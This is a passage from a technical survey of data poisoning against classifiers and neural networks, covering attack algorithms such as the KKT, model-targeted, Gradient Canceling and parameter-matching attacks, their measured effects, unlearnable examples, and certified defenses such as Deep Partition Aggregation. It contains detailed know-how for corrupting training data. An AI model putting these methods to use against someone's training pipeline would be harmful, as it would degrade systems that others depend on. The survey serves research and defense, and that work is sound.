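A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate on clean data can't exceed the average hinge loss on that data. As in the min-max attack, this average is at most the victim's total training loss, which is at most the clean classifier's total loss on the same training data. If the clean boundary runs through the feasible set, the clean classifier's hinge loss on each poisoned point is at most 1 + Size. Well-separated classes with little spread have a low clean hinge loss, which lowers the bound on the error rate.

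The bound is very loose. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 1 and u = 20, it is 124 percent, which is above the maximum possible error rate, while the optimal attack achieves 0.32 percent. Replacing the clean classifier with a better comparison classifier tightens the bound. With a 3 percent budget, this gives approximate limits of 20.1 percent for the digits 1 and 7 and 34.9 percent for Dogfish, but the best attacks reached only 3.6 and 8.7 percent. The theory therefore can't rule out much stronger attacks on the digits. The main evidence that the digits are inherently hard to poison is how well the two ratios match the results of known attacks.

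| Dataset | Clean error | Added error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A classifier with a low clean error can still be vulnerable to poisoning. Suya and colleagues created a dataset called Filtered Enron by removing the 3 percent of Enron emails nearest the clean boundary. The clean error fell almost to zero, but the attack added slightly more error than before. If Enron's classes were normal distributions with the same Sep/SD of 1.18, they would overlap enough to cause an error of about 28 percent. Enron's clean error is only 2.9 percent, so its classes must have a very different shape,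 probably with many emails just on the correct side of the boundary and a few far from it. A small shift of the boundary would then misclassify many emails.

Adult, a set of census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, is the opposite case, with a high clean error and a small increase. It fits the pattern only because the table's ratios leave out test points that the clean classifier already gets wrong. On all test points, Adult's Sep/SD is 1.45, close to Enron's. Suya and colleagues defend leaving those points out by arguing that new mistakes can come only from points that were classified correctly before. This is reasonable, but dropping a fifth of the test points, all of them misclassified, is bound to make the classes look better separated. Seven datasets, two of them nearly identical, are also a small sample for testing two ratios.

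Experiments that change one dataset at a time give better evidence. On the digits 1 and 7, Suya and colleagues let the attacker use pixel values up to 10 instead of 1. Such images are impossible in practice, but the change leaves the clean data and Sep/SD unchanged. Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the added error rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points. In another test, they replaced the 30 percent of points furthest from the boundary with copies of the nearest ones. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the added error rose to 8.1 points, but Sep/Size also fell by about half, so spread alone may not explain the increase.

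Filters work partly by shrinking the feasible set. The distance and slab filters raised Enron's Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still increased the error by 25.6 percentage points. Dogfish without a filter has a lower Sep/Size than filtered Enron but suffers much less, so poor separation is probably the larger problem on Enron. Better features can improve separation. When Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from a neural network, the attacks did less damage the longer the network had trained.

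If feature values are unlimited, an attacker can make a linear model learn any chosen parameters by adding a single point. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a short proof for linear and logistic regression without regularisation. The attacker picks any target model and adds a point whose loss gradient at that model exactly cancels the gradient from the honest data, so the target minimises the training loss.

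Hoang also shows that capping each example's gradient doesn't solve the problem when there are many features. In high dimensions, the gradients of random honest examples point in nearly unrelated directions, while the attacker can make all the poisoned gradients point the same way. If the honest features have no preferred direction, the attacker can make any chosen model a resting point of training once the number of parameters exceeds 169(H/P)², where H and P are the numbers of honest and poisoned examples. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters. At that size, however, the proof requires tens of billions of honest examples, so the result is better evidence of how vulnerability grows with dimension than of how vulnerable datasets like Enron are.

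### How many points a particular model requires

The fourth attack in the comparison comes from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, earlier work by Suya and others. Like the KKT attack, it starts from a target classifier that makes many mistakes. It then repeats two steps:

1. Train a classifier on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Add the feasible point whose loss under this classifier most exceeds its loss under the target.

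Each new poisoning point pushes the victim's training towards the target model. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, the remaining difference in loss between the victim's model and the target shrinks roughly as (log T)/T after T points, provided that some training data could produce the target. As with the KKT attack, targets that fit the clean data well take fewer points to reach.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of points. The victim learns the target θₚ only if no other classifier θ has a lower total loss. Any θ that fits the clean data better has a head start, and each poisoned point can reduce that head start only by a limited amount. Leaving out regularisation, the number of points must be at least

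(L(θₚ) − L(θ)) / max(ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θₚ; x, y)),

where L is the total loss on the clean data, ℓ is the loss on one point, and the maximum runs over the feasible set. The attacker's requirement is the highest value over all θ. In the one-dimensional example with u = 20, the correct rule's head start over the reversed rule is 3.99 per clean example, and one point can reduce it by at most 21. The ratio is 19 percent of the clean set, the same budget that the Gaussian theorem requires.

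The table shows how many poisoning points the attack used to bring a linear SVM close to a target model, and the minimum number needed to get that close. Percentages are relative to the size of the clean set.

| Dataset and target error | Points used | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 5% | 1,737 (13%) | 874 (7%) |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 (30%) |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 (38%) |
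| Dogfish, 10% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 (0.8%) |
| Dogfish, 20% | 89 (4.9%) | 45 (2.5%) |
| Dogfish, 30% | 169 (9.4%) | 83 (4.6%) |

These figures support the view that the digits are hard to poison, but each minimum applies only to one particular classifier, not to every classifier with the same error. The 2023 experiments reached a test error of 31.8 percent on Dogfish with only 54 points, fewer than the minimum of 83 for the 30 percent model here. Those experiments used an improved procedure for choosing targets that favours a low loss on clean data, which probably explains much of the difference. A target that needs fewer points may also exist for the digits.

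The model-targeted attack did about as well as the KKT attack against SVMs. It was much stronger against logistic regression, where the KKT attack requires solving a difficult non-convex problem. With 3,907 points on the digits 1 and 7, the model-targeted attack lowered accuracy to 87.1 percent, compared with 97.1 percent for the KKT attack.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learning algorithm can tolerate. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which some learner can classify it correctly with a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, in a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If an input takes 100 examples to learn, poisoning on the order of 1 percent of the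 data should be enough to reduce any learner to guessing on it.

To see the intuition behind the conjecture, suppose two data distributions differ on only 1 percent of their probability but call for different labels on the test input. A learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell which distribution it has. An attacker who changes 1 percent of the examples, on average, can make data from one distribution look exactly like data from the other. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several idealised tasks, including pure memorisation and classes that follow round Gaussian distributions. In the Gaussian case, inputs almost as close to another class's centre as to their own take the most clean data to classify correctly and the least poison to misclassify.

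The conjecture's setting favours the attacker more than the linear SVM experiments do, because the attacker can remove clean examples as well as insert new ones, and aims at a single input. An indiscriminate attacker has to damage many inputs with the same poison, and points that work against one input may do nothing to another. Suya and colleagues therefore argue that the conjecture can greatly overstate the danger from inserted points. The conjecture also doesn't account for the feasible set. Letting the attacker use brighter pixels on the digits 1 and 7 doesn't change n, the number of clean images a learner needs, yet the attacks on the SVM did over six times as much damage. In practice n is also hard to estimate, and the conjecture doesn't specify the constant factor. Separation and spread may partly determine n for linear classifiers, but nobody has derived one from the other.

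Later work has mostly continued to study attacks on single inputs. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves lower bounds on the error that a targeted attacker can force on any learner, including randomised ones. The bounds apply when the attacker's budget is below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) finds that some test inputs are much harder to poison than others and ranks them by difficulty without running an attack. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) shows that computing exactly how many label changes a dataset can withstand is NP-complete, so it computes upper and lower bounds instead.

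### The part played by the hinge loss

An SVM loses so much accuracy on Enron partly because it minimizes hinge loss. Suppose the developer could instead find the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If some linear classifier gets a share r of the clean examples wrong, then after an attacker inserts a share ε of poison, it makes at most r + ε mistakes per clean example. The classifier with the fewest mistakes can't do worse, so its error on the clean training data is also at most r + ε. With a 3 percent budget, this limits the added error to 3 points on the training emails, although the error on new emails could be higher because Enron has more features than emails.

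*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger attacker who replaces a share η of the training set. If some classifier in the permitted set fits the clean data perfectly and there is enough data, choosing the classifier with the fewest training mistakes keeps the error near 2η. The error can be this high because the chosen classifier may be wrong on all the examples the attacker removed and on an equal number of those that remain. A method that randomises its predictions can reduce the error to about η, which is the best possible in general.

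SVMs use the hinge loss because finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in the worst case. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty for well-behaved distributions, such as Gaussian features, but their method's running time grows roughly as the number of features raised to the power 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted excess error. For an excess of one percentage point, that exponent is on the order of 10,000.

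## Neural networks: injected points and perturbed training sets

The gradient attacks on SVMs rely on convex training, which has a single solution that shifts predictably when a poisoned point moves. Training is not convex for neural networks, which pass their input through layers of units that each compute a weighted sum and apply a non-linear function to it. Different starting weights can lead to different final models, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches an exact minimum.

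Researchers have tried both injecting poisoned examples into a clean training set, as in the attacks on SVMs, and adding faint noise to every training image. Injection has mostly lowered networks' accuracy by a few percentage points, while noise on every image can lower it almost to chance.

### Tracing training backwards

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues extended the gradient attack to neural networks in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). The older method needs the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which has one row and one column per weight. For a network with 450,000 weights, that matrix has about 200 billion entries.

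Back-gradient optimisation treats training as a fixed number of steps, T, instead of a problem with an exact solution. Each step changes the weights from w to w − η∇J(w), where J is the training loss and η the step size. Starting from the final weights, the attack goes back through these steps and updates two quantities. One, s, is the effect on the validation loss L of a small change in the weights at that step. The other, d, adds up the effect of moving the poisoned point x. At the start s = ∇L and d = 0, and each backward step applies

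d ← d − η s·∇ₓ∇_w J,

s ← s − η s·∇²_w J.

After T backward steps, d gives the direction in which to move the poisoned point. The attack approximates both products from gradients at nearby points, so it never builds the large matrix.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0, and is trained with the loss ½(w − x)² and a step size of 0.5. The attacker chooses x to raise w. After two training steps, w is 0.75x. Going backwards through those steps, d rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is the exact derivative of the weight after two steps with respect to x. The older method would give 1 because it assumes that training has finished, with w = x.

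Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the attack recomputes them by adding back the gradient that each step subtracted. It uses the gradient at the later weights, which is close to the original gradient if the steps are small.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained on 100 emails, letting the attacker control about 15 percent of the combined set. Error rose to as much as 30 percent for two linear classifiers and to 25 percent for a very small neural network with ten hidden units.

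The attack had little effect on a larger network. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested it on a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, using 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Adding ten poisoned images (1 percent of the clean set) raised the network's error slightly but not significantly. In the same test, the error of logistic regression rose from 2 to 4.3 percent. Poisoned images crafted against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those crafted against the network harmed logistic regression no more than random label flips did.

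### A game between attacker and victim

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Yiwei Lu, Gautam Kamath and Yaoliang Yu treat the bilevel problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training.

Their attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), alternates between the attacker and the victim, by default with one attacker step followed by 20 victim training steps. The attacker's step accounts for how the victim's weights will respond, using much the same formula as the influence attack on SVMs. The formula includes a product with an inverse matrix, and TGDA approximates that product iteratively without computing the inverse.

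TGDA also trains a second network to generate the poisoned images instead of optimising each one separately. This generator takes a clean image and its label and produces a poisoned image with the same label. Updating the generator changes all the poisoned images together, so a larger poisoning budget doesn't lengthen the attack. The generator first learns to reproduce its input, which keeps the poisoned images close to real ones. The attack did much less damage without this step.

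In tests on MNIST, Lu, Kamath and Yu added poisoned images equal to 3 percent of a clean set of 42,000. TGDA took 75 hours and lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network from 99.1 to 98.0 percent. Back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours and lowered it by only 0.09 percentage points. They also found that both back-gradient optimisation and the 2012 attack on SVMs became less effective as the training set grew, even when the poisoned share stayed the same.

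Knowing the victim's model helps the attacker, but sometimes only slightly. Poison crafted against the convolutional network lowered a fully connected network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison crafted against the fully connected network itself. Poison crafted against logistic regression lowered that network's accuracy by only 0.12 points.

### Which parameters a budget can reach

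Small losses like these could mean that the attacks are poor or that the budget is too small for any attack. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, separate these explanations by asking which model parameters an attacker can reach. Like the KKT attack on SVMs, their approach starts from target weights w that give poor accuracy. If ε is the poisoned data as a share of the clean set, the target is reachable when some permitted poison satisfies

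g(clean) + ε · g(poison) = 0,

where each g is the average gradient of the loss at w.

For logistic regression, this gives a minimum budget. Let m be a poisoned point's score under the target, taken as positive when it agrees with the point's label. The point contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ) to the gradient in the direction of w, and this is never below about −0.28. If the clean data contribute a positive amount a in that direction, they pull the weights towards zero, and the poisoned data can offset this only if ε is at least a/0.28. A target with a = 0.14 therefore requires poisoned data at least about half the size of the clean set.

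This limits the single-point attack described by Hoang. With ordinary two-class labels, one extreme point can keep logistic regression at the target only if a is negative or very close to zero. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because one point can contribute an unlimited amount in either direction.

For neural networks, the corresponding condition is necessary but not sufficient, because training may end at different weights even if the gradients cancel. As with linear models, the minimum applies only to the chosen target.

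Lu and colleagues build the poison with an attack called Gradient Canceling, which adjusts the features of the poisoned points until the two gradients nearly cancel. It keeps the original labels and doesn't have to retrain the victim during the attack. The targets come from a method that directly overwrites a trained network's weights, which shows how much damage a limited change can do. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the poisoned data equal 3 percent of the clean set. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are larger convolutional networks, and TinyImageNet is a collection of 100,000 small training images.

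| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA | Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.0% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 0.16 | – | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | – | – | 4.42 | 13.22 |

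Gradient Canceling did much more damage than TGDA with the same budget, so the older attacks were far from optimal. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 16.4 points with a budget of 10 percent and by only 18.3 points with a budget of 100 percent. The target model was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean model.

The estimated minimum budget for the CIFAR-10 target was 129 percent of the clean set, yet a budget of 3 percent did more than half of the target's damage. An attacker can benefit from aiming for a model it cannot reach, as Koh and colleagues found with their decoys. The 129 percent figure comes from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in practice. The minimum they prove for ten classes is about a quarter as large.

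The MNIST figures for Gradient Canceling also depend on letting the attack use pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the drop in accuracy shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network and from 6.10 to 3.25 for the fully connected one. The clipped attack still lowered accuracy more than TGDA did.

### Why flexible models may resist

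A flexible model can fit a poisoned point without moving its boundary elsewhere. In the six-file malware detector, one benign-labelled file at 29 made the linear SVM label every file benign. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training file would keep its boundary at 5 and add another at 19.5. It would fit the inserted file and still classify all six original files correctly. To cause errors on ordinary inputs, the attacker would have to place poisoned points among those inputs or find points that change predictions farther away.

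This would explain why label flips do so little to the networks in the table, and why poison crafted for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network. However, it is hard to tell whether a network resists poison because it is flexible or because the attack is weak. TGDA did less damage to the convolutional network than to the fully connected one, while Gradient Canceling did more. Resistance therefore doesn't simply increase with the complexity of the network, and part of the apparent resistance in 2017 and 2022 came from weak attacks.

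### Attacks on the training process

An attacker who can watch training and keep changing the poison can do far more. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) assumes that the attacker sees the network's weights at every step and adds new images to each batch of training data. The attacker chooses a harmful gradient, then searches for images that would produce a similar one. The paper's most effective version starts from the average gradient of clean data and shifts every component by a chosen multiple of its normal variation.

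When Bouaziz and colleagues made 1 percent of each training batch poison, three of four training runs on CIFAR-10 diverged, even though every poisoned image had valid pixel values. The victim used plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights in proportion to each batch's gradient. When the victim instead used Adam, a common optimizer that rescales its updates, the attack only slowed training and lowered accuracy somewhat. With Adam and 20 percent poison, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1 percent to between 61.2 and 62.5 percent, depending on the version of the attack, and the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach it instead of 4. Bouaziz and colleagues also found that stopping training early limits the damage. Their result shows that data points can imitate very harmful gradients, but the attack requires seeing the weights and replacing the poison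 at every step, which few outside attackers could do.

*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of poisoned images to attack networks whose units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. A unit that always outputs zero receives no gradient through its output and may never recover. The attacker puts a copy of the network into a state meant to make many units inactive, then creates images whose gradients in that state match those of a chosen digit. The victim starts from its own random weights and shuffles the data.

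Adding 200 such images to 60,000 MNIST images (0.33 percent of the clean set) lowered accuracy after five training passes from about 96 percent to between 86 and 88 percent in most tests. This is a large effect for so few images, but Li and colleagues ran each test only once, on one small network. Some of the poisoned networks recovered within the five passes, including those trained on 2,000 poisoned images from all ten classes, so longer training might repair others. A network would also lose about this much accuracy if it stopped recognising a single digit, and overall accuracy alone can't rule that out.

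None of these attacks uses a small, fixed set of valid images to lower a fully trained network's accuracy to chance. Gradient Canceling provides the strongest evidence that a fixed set can substantially lower accuracy after full training, but its attacker knows the network's architecture and the clean training data.

### Unlearnable examples

If the attacker can change every training image, no clean gradient is left to cancel. An outsider could rarely change every image in a developer's database, but data owners can alter their own images before publishing them, and researchers mostly propose the method as a way to protect these owners. For example, a photographer might add faint noise to pictures so that a company that collects them can't train a useful model on them. The altered pictures are called unlearnable examples. Here the "attacker" is the data owner, and the "victim" is whoever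 uses the pictures without permission.

Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced the term in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). As *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* sets out, they choose the noise δ by solving

min over w, min over δ, of the training loss on (x + δ, y),

where each image x keeps its correct label y and δ stays within a small limit. The owner trains a stand-in network and adjusts the noise to make the images easier for it to classify. This seems to help the network, but the low loss comes from a link between noise and label. Once the loss is near zero, the network has little reason to learn what the images show.

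In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues train a network, fix its weights and choose image noise that raises its loss. This produces adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a trained model misclassify them. For example, the noise might make a picture of a dog look like a cat to the fixed network. If the picture's owner publishes it with the label "dog", a new network trained on it may learn to associate features of cats with dogs.

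Yu and Sakuma compared both methods on CIFAR-10, perturbing every training image and testing ResNet-18 on clean images. Accuracy fell from 94.1 percent to 19.2 percent with error-minimising noise and to 8.2 percent with adversarial examples. Random guessing would give 10 percent. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 62.1 percent to 26.7 and 21.8 percent, respectively. The noise could change each pixel value by up to 25/255, about a tenth of the full range.

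### Noise as a shortcut

Minimising and maximising the loss have surprisingly similar effects. Da Yu, Huishuai Zhang and colleagues offered an explanation in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022). They found that the noise from several attacks is almost linearly separable, so a linear classifier can nearly always predict an image's label from its noise alone. A network can then fit the training set by learning the noise instead of the images' content. Clean test images lack the noise, so little of what the network learned helps to classify them.

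A rough calculation shows how noise can be faint to a person but easy for a linear classifier to detect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose each class has its own random pattern of pluses and minuses, and the owner moves every value by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction the pattern gives. A linear classifier can multiply each pixel value by its sign in the pattern and add up the results. The noise raises this total by about 96, because thousands of tiny changes all add up in the same direction. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the content of the images typically changes the total by only about 14.

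To test the idea, Yu, Zhang and colleagues made linearly separable noise without training a stand-in network. In Yu and Sakuma's comparison, this synthetic noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 19.1 percent, almost the same level as error-minimising noise did. This is good evidence that a simple shortcut is enough to make a dataset unlearnable. It doesn't show that every successful attack works this way, and adversarial examples may also cause networks to learn false associations between features and labels.

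### When part of the data stays clean

The effect nearly disappears when some of the training images are clean. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images in Yu and Sakuma's experiments. The share is a fraction of the whole training set, and the last column shows results for their own attack.

| Share perturbed | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial examples | Synthetic separable noise | Parameter matching |
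|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 92.8% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 91.4% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 60.2% |
| 100% | 19.2% | 8.2% | 19.1% | 19.4% |

The shortcut can't help the network classify images without noise. To lower its loss on the clean part of the training set, the network has to learn what the images show, which also helps it classify clean test images. Injecting a few unlearnable examples is even less effective. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, enlarging the clean set by 3 percent with images containing error-minimising noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.19 points.

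A network that reaches about 90 percent accuracy may have learned almost entirely from the clean images, so the protection may still have worked if the owner's aim was to make the perturbed images useless for training. But the result does mean that the owner can't spoil a model whose developer has enough other data.

Yu and Sakuma tried to do this in work first released in 2024 and revised in March 2025. They suggest that earlier methods contain a conflict, because the victim's training lowers the loss on clean images while the owner wants to raise it on other clean images from the same distribution. Like Gradient Canceling, their parameter matching attack steers the victim towards a bad model instead of maximising the loss directly.

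The owner trains two stand-in networks side by side. One learns from some clean images and the perturbed images with their correct labels. The other, the destination model, learns from the same clean images and the unperturbed originals with random wrong labels. After each training step, the owner adjusts the noise to reduce

‖destination weights − stand-in weights‖² / ‖latest change in destination weights‖².

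The denominator keeps this measure useful late in training, when the weights change little. The owner needs only other images from the same distribution as the victim's clean images. Knowing the victim's actual images improved the attack only slightly.

Parameter matching needs strong noise and a large share of the data. With 80 percent of images perturbed, accuracy fell only to 90.9 percent at a noise limit of 8/255, to 78.0 percent at 16/255 and to 60.2 percent at 25/255. With 20 percent perturbed, accuracy was still 88.4 percent at the highest limit. Yu and Sakuma consider 40 percent a reasonable requirement because a developer who could replace that much data might not need the protected images. This may hold for the publisher of a large dataset, but one person's photographs will be a tiny part of most collections gathered from the web.

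### Countermeasures and replies

A developer can try to destroy the shortcut before or during training. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson, 2023) proposes compressing the images, which discards fine detail that may include the noise. Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by covering part of an image (Cutout), blending two images (Mixup) or pasting a patch from one into another (CutMix). Adversarial training adds the most harmful small changes it can find to each training image, so the network can't rely on a pattern that equally small changes can erase.

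Data owners can prepare for adversarial training in advance. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2021) adds a third player to the min-min problem:

min over w, min over δ, max over a, of the training loss,

where a is the change that adversarial training would make. The owner looks for noise that still provides a shortcut after the worst such change. Two papers cited in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) also challenge adversarial training as a remedy. Their titles are *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* and *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*

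Yu and Sakuma tested several countermeasures against parameter matching on CIFAR-10, including orthogonal projection. This method trains the network without the features that best predict the labels, since those features are likely to be the shortcut.

| Countermeasure | 40% perturbed | 80% perturbed | 100% perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 60.2% | 19.4% |
| Cutout | 70.9% | 58.7% | 20.1% |
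| CutMix | 74.2% | 63.5% | 24.3% |
| Mixup | 75.0% | 67.1% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training | 74.1% | 63.4% | 44.9% |
| Orthogonal projection | 57.3% | 47.2% | 20.6% |

Adversarial training recovered the most accuracy when every image was perturbed, but even then the network got more than half of the test images wrong. None of the methods helped much when some images were clean, and orthogonal projection lowered accuracy, possibly because it also removed useful features. The comparison doesn't include compression.

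A much simpler check defeated the attack every time. If the developer knows where each image came from, they can train a separate model on each source and test it on clean data. A source whose images are all perturbed produces a very poor model, so the developer can leave that source out. Yu and Sakuma reply that this requires extra computation and that the owner still succeeds, because the developer no longer uses the data. That is a good answer for an owner who wants to protect their data, but an attacker who wants to damage the developer's model fails completely if the developer excludes the perturbed images.

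*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) questions how unlearnable such data really are, and *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) continues the work on attacks. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022), Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warned of "a false sense of security", and the objection they raised there applies to any new form of noise. An owner must choose the noise before publishing a picture and can't change copies that others have already downloaded, so a developer can keep those copies and wait for a training method that removes or ignores the noise.

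## Training methods and guarantees that limit the damage

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Some researchers therefore try to prove a limit, called a certificate, on the damage that any attack within a given poisoning budget can do.

### A ceiling on the loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a defense that removes every training example outside a feasible set F and then trains a classifier with a convex loss, such as an SVM. They first consider a fixed F, which the poison can't influence.

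As in the bound for linear SVMs above, the trained classifier's loss on the clean data can't exceed any other classifier θ's total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Leaving out regularisation, and with ε as a share of the clean set, this gives

average clean loss under attack ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε · (highest loss of θ on any point in F).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which points the attacker inserts. It is an upper bound for every θ, so the developer can search for the θ that makes it lowest.

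Suppose an attacker can insert one file with a score from 0 to 10 into the training data of the six-file malware detector, with C = 1. The clean SVM has no loss on the six original files, a regularisation term of 0.06 and a loss of at most 2.67 on the inserted file, so its objective is at most 2.73. Retraining minimises this objective, so the retrained SVM's objective is also at most 2.73. Each misclassified original file adds at least 1 to it, so the retrained SVM can misclassify at most two of them. If the attacker can insert a file with a score of 29, the bound rises to 9.06, which doesn't rule out errors on all six.

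The search for the lowest ceiling also produces an attack, the basic version of the min-max attack described earlier. Each classifier the algorithm tries gives a ceiling, and the lowest of these is the certificate. The points the algorithm collects along the way form the attack. The training loss this attack causes falls short of the certificate by at most the algorithm's average regret. Regret is the extra loss the algorithm incurs by changing classifiers as it goes, compared with using the best single classifier throughout. Average regret shrinks as the number of poisoned points grows, so on a large dataset the attack causes nearly the highest training loss possible.

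The certificate bounds training loss, and the bound extends to errors on new inputs only under two assumptions. The clean training loss must be close to the test loss, which fails if the classifier overfits. The filter must also remove few clean examples that matter, because the calculation assumes that the developer trains on all the clean data. Even then, the bound applies only to the average. If the guarantee is at most 7 percent error, all of those errors could fall in one small region, so it doesn't rule out a local shift of the decision boundary.

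### When the poison moves the filter

Steinhardt and colleagues combined the distance and slab filters, first using the true class centres, which no real developer would know, and then using centres estimated from the poisoned data. The table shows the highest test error their attacks caused, with budgets given as shares of the clean set.

| Dataset and budget | Clean error | True centres | Certified limit, true centres | Estimated centres |
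|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 30% | 1% | 4% or less | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish, 30% | 1% | 4% or less | 10% | 22% |
| IMDB, 3% | 12% | 23% | – | – |

On IMDB, 3 percent poison nearly doubled the error even though the filter used the true class centres. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. These irrelevant words give the attacker more room to place poison that passes the filter, without moving the classes further apart. The certificate is also much looser on text, partly because it allows fractional word counts, which no real review can have.

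When the class centres are estimated from the poisoned data, the poison changes the feasible set. The attack on the digits puts almost all its poison at one point. The two digits are about equally common, so poison equal to 30 percent of the clean set makes up about 38 percent of the class whose label it carries. This moves that class's centre about 38 percent of the way towards the poison. The line between the two centres then turns, and the slab filter turns with it, letting in points it would otherwise reject.

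When the filter is fitted to poisoned data, the proof that the attack nearly reaches the ceiling also no longer applies. An attacker facing a fixed filter can judge each point separately, but one facing a fitted filter has to choose all the points together, and a mixture of two sets that pass may not pass. At budgets of 5 percent or less, the calculation still certified the classifier on the digit data, with a worst-case training loss of 0.12.

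Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the certificate to test a defence on known clean datasets during design, because a developer can't compute it from data that may be poisoned. The certificate also doesn't cover neural networks, where an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

### A vote among separately trained models

Another approach changes the learner to limit each example's influence. In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the developer divides the training data into k slices, trains a separate model on each, and uses the class with the most votes as the prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prove how many changes to the training set the vote can withstand.

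DPA assigns each example to a slice based only on that example's content. For images, it adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of slices, k, and uses the remainder as the slice number. Inserting one example therefore can't move any other example to a different slice. Training must also produce the same model whenever a slice has the same contents, so the researchers sort the examples and fix the random seed.

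Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate slice of the data, vote 70 to 30 that a file is malicious. Inserting or deleting one training example affects one slice, so it changes at most one vote. Each switched vote cuts the lead of 40 by two. After 19 switches, "malicious" still leads 51 to 49, so 19 insertions or deletions cannot change the result. Twenty could produce a 50-50 tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide.

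DPA gives ties to the class with the lower number in its list of labels. The certified number of changes is

(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With several classes, the rival is whichever one gives the smallest result. In the example, the certificate is 20 if "malicious" wins ties and 19 if it doesn't. Replacing an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new example may belong to a different slice. The 70-to-30 vote can therefore withstand nine replacements under either rule.

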